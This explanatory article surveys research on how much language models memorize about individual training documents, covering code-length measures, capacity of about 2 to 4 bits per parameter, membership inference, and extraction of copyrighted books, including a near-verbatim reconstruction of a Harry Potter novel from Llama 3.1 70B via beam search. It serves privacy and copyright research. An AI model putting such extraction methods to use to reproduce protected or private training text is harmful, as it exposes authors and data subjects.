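# How much information a trained network can retain about a single document

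## What does it mean for a network to retain information about a document?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the network predicts a body of data better. Afterwards, the data can be deleted and only the weights kept. Yet some trained networks can reproduce passages of their training text word for word, so the weights must hold information about particular documents. How much they can hold about any one document matters for copyright, privacy, and attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The answer depends on what counts as information about a document, and researchers use several measures that do not always agree.

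Most of the research concerns language models. A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the token that does come next in the training text. To produce new text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. After "Harry", a model may usually produce "Potter" but sometimes "Truman". *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) uses this example to explain in what sense a model stores anything. The weights determine the probability of every possible text, and if they retain information about a document, its probability is higher than it would otherwise have been. Nobody can point to the particular weights that hold the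 document, as one can point to a file on a disk.

### From probabilities to bits

The information a network retains about a document is measured in bits. Each bit halves the number of remaining possibilities, so picking out one text among 1,024 equally likely ones takes ten bits. In general, if a model gives a text probability p, encoding the text using the model takes −log₂ p bits, which is called the text's code length.

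Arithmetic coding, a compression method from the 1970s, turns the probability into a string of binary digits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) illustrates the method with the four letters AIXI. The coder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first letters in proportion to their probabilities. The letter A has probability 0.45, so the coder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45 and divides it among the possible second letters in the same way. The letter I has probability 0.6 after an A, which leaves the interval from 0.09 to 0.36. After the last letter, the width of the remaining interval is the product of the four letters' probabilities, which is the probability of the whole string. The coder then writes enough binary digits to identify a number inside that interval. Each digit halves the range, so an interval of width p takes about −log₂ p digits,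 and AIXI becomes 0101010. A receiver with the same model repeats the divisions to recover the letters. With exact arithmetic, the code is at most two bits longer than −log₂ p, however long the text is.

Training already optimizes the network to shorten this code. The training loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) explains that multiplying these probabilities is equivalent to adding the losses. The summed loss on a document is therefore its code length, after converting from nats to bits if the logarithm is natural.

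Delétang and colleagues measured how far the code shrinks in practice. Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. On random data, the output was slightly longer than the input. When they counted the weights as part of the compressed file, the Wikipedia figure rose above 1,400%. A receiver can recover the text from the short code only if they already have the weights, which supply the information the code leaves out.

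Entropy and mutual information are the average versions of these quantities in information theory. The entropy of a source, H(X), is the smallest average code length that any code can reach for texts X from that source. The mutual information between the texts and a trained model T is I(X, T) = H(X) − H(X | T), the average number of bits by which having the model reduces uncertainty about the text.

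Retained information is easiest to measure with random text, because no token helps to predict the next. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2 to the power 11, each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that was not trained on a sequence therefore needs at least 704 bits on average to encode it. If a trained model encodes one of its training sequences in 100 bits, its weights hold 604 bits about that sequence.

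A large saving is very unlikely to be luck. The probabilities that a model gives to all possible sequences add up to one, so only a few sequences can get much more than an equal share. If the model was trained without a given random sequence, the chance that it shortens the encoding of that sequence by k bits or more is at most 2 to the power −k. Savings on separate random sequences also add up. Morris and colleagues enlarged the dataset until the total saving stopped growing, and used that total to estimate the whole network's capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

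### Subtracting what the language accounts for

Retention is harder to measure for ordinary text, because a model can compress an English sentence either by having stored it or by having learned English in general. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) give the example of a model that continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". It may do so because the name is a common placeholder, whether or not the full sentence occurs in its training data. To identify such cases, they checked whether a continuation stays probable after many unrelated openings. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, this was true of between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would label as memorized. The check takes less computation than retraining and tracks its results only roughly (a correlation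 of 0.71 over 50 examples), but the correction is clearly large.

One can calculate the correction exactly for an artificial language. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that learns six-token strings over a vocabulary of 60 tokens. Encoding a string takes 35.44 bits with uniform guessing. It would take 20.93 bits with a model that had learned the rules perfectly but had no record of which strings occurred in training. Learning the rules can therefore account for a reduction of up to 14.51 bits, and only a code length below 20.93 bits is a sign that the model has retained information about the particular string.

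For natural language nobody has the exact rules, and a second model has to stand in for them. This reference model captures the language in general but, ideally, had no access to the document. Morris and colleagues use the term unintended memorization for what is left after the subtraction. Write X for the data, T for the trained model and R for the true process that generates the data. The entropy form of their definition is

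unintended memorization = H(X | R) − H(X | R, T)

The first term is the uncertainty about the data that remains for someone who knows the generating process perfectly. The second is the uncertainty that remains once this person also has the trained model. Both terms are averages over the datasets and models that could have arisen, whereas an investigator usually has a single model t and a single document x. For that situation the definition replaces entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string:

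unintended memorization of x = K(x | r) − K(x | r, t)

Here r is the reference model. No algorithm can compute K exactly, so Morris and colleagues estimate both terms from code lengths. They estimate the first as −log₂ p(x | r) and the second as the document's code length under whichever of the two models gives it the higher probability. The result is the difference between the two models' code lengths if the trained model gives the higher probability, and zero otherwise. They also prove that the Kolmogorov version, averaged over documents and training runs, stays within a constant of the entropy version, and that this constant does not grow with the size of the model or the dataset.

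Their recurring example is a training document that contains the question "What is 2 to the power 100?" and the answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376. A random 31-digit number would take about 103 bits to encode. A model that can do the arithmetic may give the right answer a probability close to one, saving nearly all of those bits without having retained anything from the document. A reference model with the same skill saves them too, so the difference between the two models' savings is close to zero.

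The method's weak point is that subtraction removes only what the reference model can do. If the reference model in the example could not multiply, the full 103 bits would count as memorization. *TRAP* (2026) raises this problem for fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. Subtracting a general-purpose reference removes the contribution of grammar and stock phrases but does not remove what the task teaches, so a model that has learned the task well appears to have memorized text that was never in its training data.

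Estimates can also be too low. In their experiments on real text, Morris and colleagues used reference models whose larger training sets included the smaller model's documents, so any bits that the reference retained about those documents were not counted. Arithmetic coding also counts only information that helps predict the text from left to right, and they suggest that better compression schemes could make the estimates more accurate. Outside the random-token setting, then, a figure in bits is an estimate that depends on the reference model and the method of reading the weights.

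### Four things that researchers measure

**Stored bits** come from the formula above, which uses only the probabilities that two models assign to a text. It requires no knowledge of the training procedure and works for a single document, and the result can be compared with the size of the network.

**Extraction** means getting a model to output text from its training data, word for word or nearly so. In a common test, researchers give the model the opening of a training passage, often 50 tokens, and check whether its most probable continuation matches the original. Other tests sample many continuations or directly compute the probability the model assigns to the original. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) argues that memorization happens during training and is a property of the model, while extraction is one way of revealing it.

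**Membership inference** is the attempt to decide from a model's behavior whether a given document was in its training data. The simplest version counts every text with a loss below a cutoff as a member. Since some texts have a low loss under any model, stronger versions compare the model with reference models. One such score, described in *TRAP*, is the average difference per token between the model's log probabilities and a reference model's. Apart from units, this is the difference in code length divided by the length of the text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 reference models of up to a billion parameters to test how well this approach can work, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Under typical training conditions, a random training text outscored a random outside text less than 70% of the time,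 where guessing would give 50%.

**Counterfactual memorization** is how much better a model does on a document when trained with it than when trained without it. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) estimated it by training 400 models for each of three collections of about two million documents, each model on a random quarter of the collection. A document's score is the average share of its tokens that models trained with it predicted correctly, minus the same average for models trained without it. A news item in capital letters scored 0.65. Notices about stock options that followed a fixed template scored below 0.04, because models trained without a particular notice still learned the template from its many near-copies. The hardest documents also scored low, since even the models trained on them failed to learn them.

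Measuring counterfactual memorization with log probability instead of accuracy, as Tiwari and colleagues did, makes it a difference in code length. Morris and colleagues therefore treat it as a case of their own definition in which the reference is a model of the same family. The method requires a great deal of training, so it is impractical for the largest models.

### How the measures relate

If a passage can be extracted from a model, the model has stored information about it, provided that the passage was not predictable anyway. Suppose a trained model reproduces a passage with probability 1/2, and a reference model given the same prompt would do so with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰. The trained model then holds about 199 bits about the passage. For a short or formulaic passage, the two probabilities may hardly differ, in which case extraction implies little stored information.

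Researchers disagree about how often a model completes text by generalizing rather than by retaining it. When Morris and colleagues trained models on large deduplicated datasets, the extraction rate for training text fell to almost exactly the rate for text outside the set, and they concluded that the successful extractions were due to generalization. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) deleted the sequences a model could complete from its training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Many of these had near-copies left in the data, and others followed simple patterns such as counting. With a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, the new model completed only about 1%.

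Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that such results do not make extraction unreliable as evidence, but show that it needs a baseline from comparable text the model cannot have memorized. They tested OLMo 2, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia articles from before and after its training cutoff. It completed 7.54% of ten-token passages from the older articles and 1.84% of those from the newer ones. For 50-token passages, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Both sides subtract what a model could produce without the document, which changes the estimate little for long passages.

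Stored information is not always extractable, so a failed extraction is poor evidence that nothing was stored. Cooper and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B assigned to passages from *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data, and from a later novel by the same author. After they removed the later novel's quotations from earlier works, passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* had a higher probability than any passage in the later novel. Yet only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would be produced verbatim within 100,000 attempts. The least probable passages in the 68.5% had a probability of about 10⁻²¹, and producing one would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. The 68.5% figure is less secure than the 12.3% because it depends on a single comparison book, but most of the passages it counts were at least 100,000 times more probable than any in that book.

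A document can be identified as training data even when none of it can be extracted. Suppose the trained model codes a random 704-bit sequence in 680 bits. Fewer than one in 16 million sequences outside the training data would save 24 bits by chance, so an observer can be almost certain that the model was trained on this one. The probability that the model generates the whole sequence is still only 2 to the power −680. Morris and colleagues observed the same pattern with real text. In some of their models, a simple loss cutoff identified training documents with an F1 score of 0.97 (a combined measure of missed members and false alarms, on which 1 is perfect), while the extraction rate was 0.

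In large models, extraction can seem easier than membership inference, mostly because the two are measured differently. A membership score is an average over many documents, most of which have left very little trace in the model, whereas extraction needs only a few documents that have left a strong one. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes extraction from large models as fairly easy but reliable membership inference as extremely hard, and Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between success at the two.

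Stored bits can be divided this unevenly among documents. For documents drawn independently of one another, Morris and colleagues prove that the total of the bits retained about each document cannot exceed the bits retained about the dataset, which in turn cannot exceed the entropy of the trained model. (The first bound can fail when the dataset contains copies, because the bits stored for one text count again for each copy.) Suppose a network can store one million bits and is trained on 10,000 random sequences of 704 bits each. It can retain at most 100 bits per sequence on average. But it could also store about 1,420 sequences completely and nothing of the others, and the total doesn't determine which ones. Limiting what is retained about each individual document requires another kind of argument, such as differential privacy, which restricts how much any one record can change the outcome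 of training. Interpreting a claimed limit on retention therefore requires knowing whether it applies to the average document, to every document, or only to the sum over all of them.

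## How many bits can a whole network store?

A network's capacity is the largest number of bits about its training data that training can make it store. Capacity limits the sum of what the network retains about all its documents, so it tightly limits the average per document, but it barely limits how much the network can retain about any particular one.

### Filling a network with random text

Morris and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with one to eight layers and roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters. GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. For each version, they drew N of the random 704-bit sequences from the previous section and trained a new network on them for a million steps, with 2,048 sequences per step. They calculated the stored total by subtracting the code length of the whole dataset under the trained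 network from 704 × N. They repeated this for larger datasets, with five random seeds for each size, and took the highest total as that version's capacity.

Networks stored small datasets completely, so the total number of bits stored at first rose in proportion to N, then leveled off beyond a certain dataset size. A network with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, enough to store about 35,700 sequences in full. Capacity grew almost in proportion to network size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter, though individual networks ranged from 2.9 to 3.9.

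These networks stored each parameter as a 16-bit number. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 32-bit numbers, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so training evidently uses few of the extra bits to store information.

A weight file of B bits can take at most 2^B different values, so it can carry at most B bits of information about the training data. For a network with 16-bit parameters, this limit is 16 bits per parameter, more than four times the measured figure.

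The measured figure is a lower bound on what the weights could hold, because training changes the weights in small steps and may miss settings that would store more. Code length also misses any stored information that does not help to predict the next token. Too little training can also lower the figure. One network stored less with datasets of 4 and 8 million sequences than with smaller ones, but its million training steps had given it only about 500 and 250 passes over the data. Morris and colleagues expect that with more training the totals would have kept rising toward the plateau.

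### Why other experiments give other figures

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier arrived at about 2 bits per parameter by counting facts instead of tokens. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained models on short biographies that stated these facts in varying sentences. With 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, one person's attributes carry about 47 bits. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Their count excludes anything a model stored about how the biographies were worded.

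The figure of 2 bits holds when each fact appears 1,000 times in training, and it falls to 1 bit with 100 appearances. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were "junk" and each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell by a further factor of 20. Adding a special token at the start of every useful passage reduced this loss to a factor of 2, apparently because the model learned which text was worth storing. A network trained on a mixed collection may therefore retain far less about rare facts than its measured capacity would allow.

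Allen-Zhu and Li also rounded the weights after training. Rounding to 8 bits lost none of the stored facts, but rounding to 4 bits reduced them to 0.7 bits per parameter. An 8-bit weight can hold at most 8 bits, so the facts must take up at least a quarter of the available space, or 2 of every 8 bits.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier estimates were too low because the networks were tuned lightly and trained briefly. They used random facts written as triples, such as (Paris, capital of, France), and searched for the smallest network that could learn every fact in a dataset. They tuned the training settings extensively and showed each network every fact up to 40,000 times. The number of facts a network could learn grew exponentially with its width (the number of values it uses to represent each token).

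This result is consistent with a limit on storage per parameter. Every person or place in the dataset had its own token, and every token needs its own row of parameters in the embedding table. The largest dataset had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities. Each fact picks out one of those entities, which takes about 14 bits, so the dataset carried about 700,000 bits. The smallest network that learned it had about 316,000 parameters in the embedding table and only 4,617 elsewhere. Counting all of them gives 2.2 bits per parameter. For the six largest datasets, the figure stayed between 2.04 and 2.19, and statistical tests favored curves that level off over curves that keep rising.

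In theory, a network can store more bits per parameter, but only if each parameter has more digits. Basareh and colleagues cite a theorem by Kajitsuka and Sato that a transformer can memorize N labels with about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors. If the labels are arbitrary yes-or-no answers, they contain N bits. By the file-size limit, √N parameters can hold N bits only if each parameter has about √N binary digits. For a million labels, that would be about 1,000 binary digits per parameter, but practical networks use 16 or 32.

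Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the random-sequence method to adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train on top of a frozen model, often to specialize it on private data. The common type, LoRA, leaves a large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, this adds only r(m + n) parameters, where r, the rank, is a small number such as 16.

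Adapters on a model with 2.2 million parameters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, depending on their rank and position. An adapter of rank 16 stored 3.40 bits per parameter and one of rank 1 stored 2.39. At equal size, adapters on the layers that process each token separately stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while adapters on the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, stored 2.03. Training all the weights of the same model gave 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues found at the same numerical precision.

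One obstacle for adapters is that the frozen model was trained to predict ordinary language. Before any adapter training, the small model needed 1,165 bits on average to encode a random sequence, 461 more than uniform guessing needs. An adapter has to remove this excess before any bits count as stored. The frozen model can also limit the adapter by keeping every token's probability low. For this reason, an adapter on a frozen model with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. After Tan and colleagues added one trainable number that scaled the model's outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter.

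Tan and colleagues also found that measured capacity was 14% to 34% lower after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000, and the last doubling of training length still added 2% to 7%. On Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, rank-1 adapters reached 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter and were still improving when training stopped. At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. These figures are for adapters trained to store as much as possible. Ordinary fine-tuning stores less, by an amount that depends on the training method.

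The lowest estimate, 0.785 bits per parameter, comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026). The networks were tiny, with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, and each example had only one random label to memorize, worth about 6.8 bits. The training settings also discouraged memorization. Dropout switched off a random 20% of certain internal values at each step, and strong weight decay pulled the weights toward zero. Song and Ye did not measure capacity without these settings, so it is unclear how much each one affected the estimate. They needed a consistent measure for their own networks and do not present the figure as a limit for transformers in general.

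| Study | What the network stores | Conditions | Bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | Whole network, 16-bit and 32-bit | 3.5 and 3.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | Whole network, 1,000 and 100 repetitions | 2 and 1 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, all recalled correctly | Whole network, up to 40,000 repetitions | 2.0 to 2.2 |
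| Tan and colleagues | Random token sequences | LoRA adapter on a small frozen model | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Song and Ye | One random label per sequence | Tiny network with dropout and weight decay | 0.8 |

The experiments that trained whole networks for a long time without such restraints found capacities between 2 and 4 bits per parameter. Part of the remaining gap comes from how the bits are counted. Measurements with random sequences include every token a network can predict better than chance, whereas a count of facts includes only the answers.

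### Estimating the size of closed models

If storage per parameter is roughly constant, one can estimate a network's size from how much it knows. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) applies this idea to models whose developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, do not publish their sizes. Li tested 201 models on obscure facts that nobody can work out by reasoning, such as the founding year of a minor museum or the specialty of a little-known computer scientist. Capacity figures of 2 to 4 bits per parameter motivate the method, but Li estimates size from accuracy instead of counting bits. Li fitted a line to 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points of accuracy, and size accounts for 91% of the variation between models. Li then estimates a closed model's size by finding the point on the line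 that matches its score.

The estimates are rough. The 90% prediction interval extends about 3.2-fold in each direction, so the estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Very few open models have more than a trillion parameters, so the fitted line rests on little data at that end. Refusals also distort the results, because declining to answer gets the same score as not knowing. The method puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and treats such figures as lower bounds.

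Choices about scoring can matter even more. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reproduced the first version of the study and found two errors. Contrary to the study's description, the code replaced negative scores on a difficulty level with zero, which inflated the scores of small models. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both errors reduced the estimates for the largest closed models from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, though Sturb and LawrenceC did not trust the lower figure either. In reply, Li listed estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion under several scoring rules, and conceded that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised version, which gives the 4.7 trillion figure, no longer penalizes wrong answers.

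The general link between size and knowledge is much better supported than the individual estimates. Among open models of equal size, recall of rare facts barely changed between 2023 and 2026, while scores on reasoning tests rose quickly. Sturb and LawrenceC tried several ways to overturn this result using the original data and could not. A limit on how many facts parameters can store would explain it, but so could developers training on similar data in similar ways.

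Some models divide their weights into groups called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Li's results show that the total number of parameters in these models predicted factual knowledge better than the number used per token. Allen-Zhu and Li had found the same in controlled experiments, where a model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its weights per token, yet an ordinary model of the same total size had only 1.3 times its capacity.

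### When the data exceed the capacity

Once a network is full, adding more random text can only reduce how much it stores about each sequence. Ordinary text has regularities, and a network that learns them shortens the code for many documents. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with 64-token passages from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. When the dataset was small relative to the network's capacity, the network memorized individual passages and predicted other text poorly. Its predictions on other text were worst when the information in the dataset roughly equaled the capacity, then improved rapidly with larger datasets, a pattern known as double descent. Unintended memorization, measured against a stronger reference model, rose at first and then fell as the networks began to generalize.

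Morris and colleagues suggest an explanation: a network that can no longer store each passage separately has to share information between passages, and information that many passages share is likely to apply to new text as well. On this account, a model trained on far more data than it can hold uses much of its capacity for general patterns, so the bits specific to its training documents add up to less than its full capacity.

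However, a network can generalize before it reaches its capacity. Song and Ye trained networks on division modulo a prime number, where every answer follows from a rule. For the prime 113, memorizing the training answers would take about 43,000 bits, which by their measure of capacity requires about 55,000 parameters. Somewhat larger networks could have memorized all the answers but learned the rule straight away. Only still larger networks consistently memorized first and generalized later, a delay known as grokking. This began at a size closely related to the one at which networks became faster at memorizing random labels than at learning the rule. In these experiments, the outcome depended on both the network's capacity and which solution training reached first.

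(Morris and colleagues originally used the word grokking for the switch they observed as datasets grew. The 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, describes the same switch in its abstract without the term.)

### What the total implies for one document

The sum rule from the previous section, which limits the total retained about independent documents, has a short proof. Suppose someone receives the documents X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ one after another and also has the trained network T. The information that T carries about the whole collection is the sum of what it adds about each document, given all the earlier ones. Since the documents are independent, the earlier ones reveal nothing about the next one by themselves. Having them can make the network more informative about the next document, but never less. What T adds at each step is therefore at least I(Xᵢ, T), the information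 it carries about that document alone, and so

I(X₁, T) + … + I(Xₙ, T) ≤ I(X₁…Xₙ, T) ≤ capacity.

The first two quantities need not be equal. A network could, for example, store only the token-by-token differences between two random texts. It would then carry no information about either text alone, but anyone who had one text could use the network to recover the other.

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is 28.8 billion bits. That is an average of about 0.002 bits per training token, or about 2 bits for a document of 1,000 tokens. Two bits make a document only four times as probable as it would be under a reference model.

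If a good language model needs about 3 bits per token for text it has never seen, the 1,000-token document contains about 3,000 bits, and the average share of 2 bits is less than a thousandth of that. The Llama 2 result from the previous section supports the 3-bit figure, because compressing Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size takes about 0.7 bits per character, and a token averages roughly four characters.

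This conclusion does not depend on the exact capacity or on whether measurements from small networks carry over to large ones. Even if all 16 bits in each parameter stored training data, the average would be only 8.5 bits per document.

However, the average is a poor guide to how much the network stores about any particular document. The 15 trillion tokens make up 15 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. The network could use its 28.8 billion bits to store about 2 bits about each document, or to store 9.6 million documents completely and nothing about the rest. In general, a network with capacity C can hold k or more bits about each of at most C/k independent documents.

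Even a long document would use very little of a large network's capacity. At 3 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens contains about 300,000 bits beyond what a model can predict from knowing the language. A network with 70 billion parameters can store about 252 billion bits at 3.6 bits per parameter, so the novel would take up about a millionth of its capacity. With Song and Ye's much lower figure, it would take up about five millionths. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the novel would exceed a network's capacity only if the network had fewer than about 83,000 parameters, not counting those it needs for the language itself. The 10-megabyte adapter that Tan and colleagues describe would have room for more than 250 such novels.

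Networks of practical size have enough capacity to store any single document completely, and researchers have recovered passages of books from large models. Whether a network stores a given document depends on how training distributes that capacity.

### Copies and shared text

The exception for copies can be large. If a training set contains the same 3,000-bit document 1,000 times, a network that has stored the document holds 3,000 bits, but adding up what it holds about each copy gives 3 million bits. The sum over copies can exceed the network's capacity, so the average per copy can far exceed 2 bits. The information about the collection as a whole, in which repeated text counts once, stays within the capacity.

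Copies are also hard to remove. FineWeb was already deduplicated, but when Morris and colleagues cut its text into 64-token passages, 1% to 2% of the passages were duplicates, so the researchers had to deduplicate again.

Partial overlap between documents has a similar effect. News reports about the same event repeat names and figures, contracts reuse standard clauses, and many books quote the same famous lines. A network can store such material once and shorten the code for every document that contains it. The limit of about 2 bits applies to the average document only if the documents share nothing beyond the general patterns of the language. A clause that recurs in thousands of contracts can account for hundreds of stored bits in each contract but use the network's capacity only once.

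## How much of a single document can be recovered from a model?

A network of practical size has enough capacity to store any single document, but measuring that capacity does not show which documents it has stored. Researchers find out by trying to extract the text. They have recovered nearly all of a few famous novels from some models, but almost nothing of most other books.

### The standard test

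In the standard test, researchers give the model a prefix of 50 consecutive tokens from a training document. The model continues with the most probable token at each step, a method called greedy decoding. Researchers count the passage as extracted if the model's first 50 tokens exactly match the next 50 in the document.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, as the shortest match that researchers generally accept as evidence of memorization, because shorter matches are often coincidence. Cooper and colleagues measured the effect of length with the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. When the target was a single token, the model got it right for 65% of Wikipedia passages from its training data and 58% of passages from newer articles. With 50-token targets, it completed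 only one of the 5,000 newer passages, and that passage contained older text.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more training text if they are larger, if the text occurs more often in the training data, or if the prompt is longer.

A test based on greedy decoding gives only a yes or no, and one punctuation mark can change the result. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. After a prefix from the novel, Meta's Llama 1 13B assigned a probability of 14.3% to the exact text and 14.8% to a continuation that ends with an ellipsis instead of a period. The passage fails the greedy test, although sampling from the model would produce it word for word about one time in seven.

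### From probability to bits

A newer version of the test, probabilistic extraction, uses the probability itself. If the passage consists of the tokens x₁ to x₁₀₀, the probability that the model continues the prefix with the exact original is

p = p(x₅₁ | x₁…x₅₀) × p(x₅₂ | x₁…x₅₁) × … × p(x₁₀₀ | x₁…x₉₉)

Calculating p doesn't require generating any text. Running the model once over all 100 tokens gives the 50 probabilities that are multiplied to get p. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* counts a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts on average. This is stricter than it sounds, because the model has to give the 50 correct tokens a geometric average probability of at least 87%.

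The code length −log₂ p is the number of bits still missing for someone who has the model and the prefix. At the 0.1% threshold, about 10 bits are missing, or 0.2 bits per token. The retained bits are, as before, the difference from the code length under a reference model, which gives the same 50 tokens a probability of q:

retained bits ≈ log₂ p − log₂ q

If unseen prose takes an average of 3 bits per token, as the previous section assumed, then 50 tokens take 150 bits and the model has retained about 140 of them. A particular passage may be much easier to predict than average, in which case the model has retained less.

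Cooper and colleagues measured a more cautious baseline using four pairs of matched books, one of which was *The Da Vinci Code* and the later novel described in the first section. Excluding quotations from older works, the most predictable passage in each later book had a probability between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, which corresponds to 70 to 90 bits. A passage at the 0.1% threshold therefore has a code 60 to 80 bits shorter than that of the most predictable unseen passage.

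The same comparison shows how much of each training book has an unusually short code:

| Book in the training data | Code length of the most predictable passage in the later book | Share of the training book with a shorter code | Share with a code at least 17 bits shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 70 bits | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 90 bits | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 80 bits | 31.3% | 28.4% |
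| *Killer Instinct* | 80 bits | almost none | almost none |

The rule for choosing tokens affects these figures. Both studies calculated p for top-40 sampling, in which a program keeps only the 40 most probable next tokens and scales up their probabilities to add up to one. If the 40 tokens hold 95% of the probability at every step, the scaling shortens the apparent code by nearly 4 bits over 50 tokens. A single token outside the top 40 gives the whole passage a probability of zero, and therefore an infinite code length (−log₂ 0). This happened to 89.6% of the unseen Wikipedia passages. A careful count of retained bits would therefore use the model's full probabilities. The difference is small for strongly memorized text, because the correct token has most of the probability at nearly every step.

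### Whole books from open models

Most extraction studies sample passages at random from a large collection, which reveals little about any one document. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* examines single books from beginning to end. The researchers tested 100-token passages starting every ten characters, which produced about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They calculated each book's coverage, the share of its characters that lie in at least one extracted continuation.

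They applied this method to 14 models with public weights and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. They drew 100 of the books at random and chose the others deliberately, including popular titles, obscure ones, and books by authors who were suing Meta. The results therefore do not give the proportion of all books that a model has memorized.

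Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized the most, had memorized less than 2% of most books, and only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 could be extracted from it. But it had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and 96.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Passages to which it assigned a probability of at least 50% covered 43% of the Harry Potter novel. For each of these passages, the model lacks at most one bit of the perhaps 150 bits needed to specify the text.

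Coverage of the same book also varied between models of similar size. For *The Alchemist* it was 49.1% with Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% with DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model. (The next section discusses why models retain some popular books so well.)

To measure coverage, the tester has to supply a piece of the original before every continuation, so high coverage does not mean that a user could get the book out of the model. The researchers therefore tried to recover the Harry Potter novel without this help. They gave Llama 3.1 70B only the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" from the first line, and the model then continued its own output, 50 tokens at a time. They used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at each step and finally selects the most probable one. They intervened only to insert the next chapter heading whenever the model would otherwise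 have ended the text.

The output was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page novel, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most differences were in formatting, such as spacing and capital letters. Since the opening words and chapter headings carry very little information, almost all of the text came from the weights. The researchers found settings that worked after a handful of trials, and they stress that this novel is an extreme case.

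### Counting near copies

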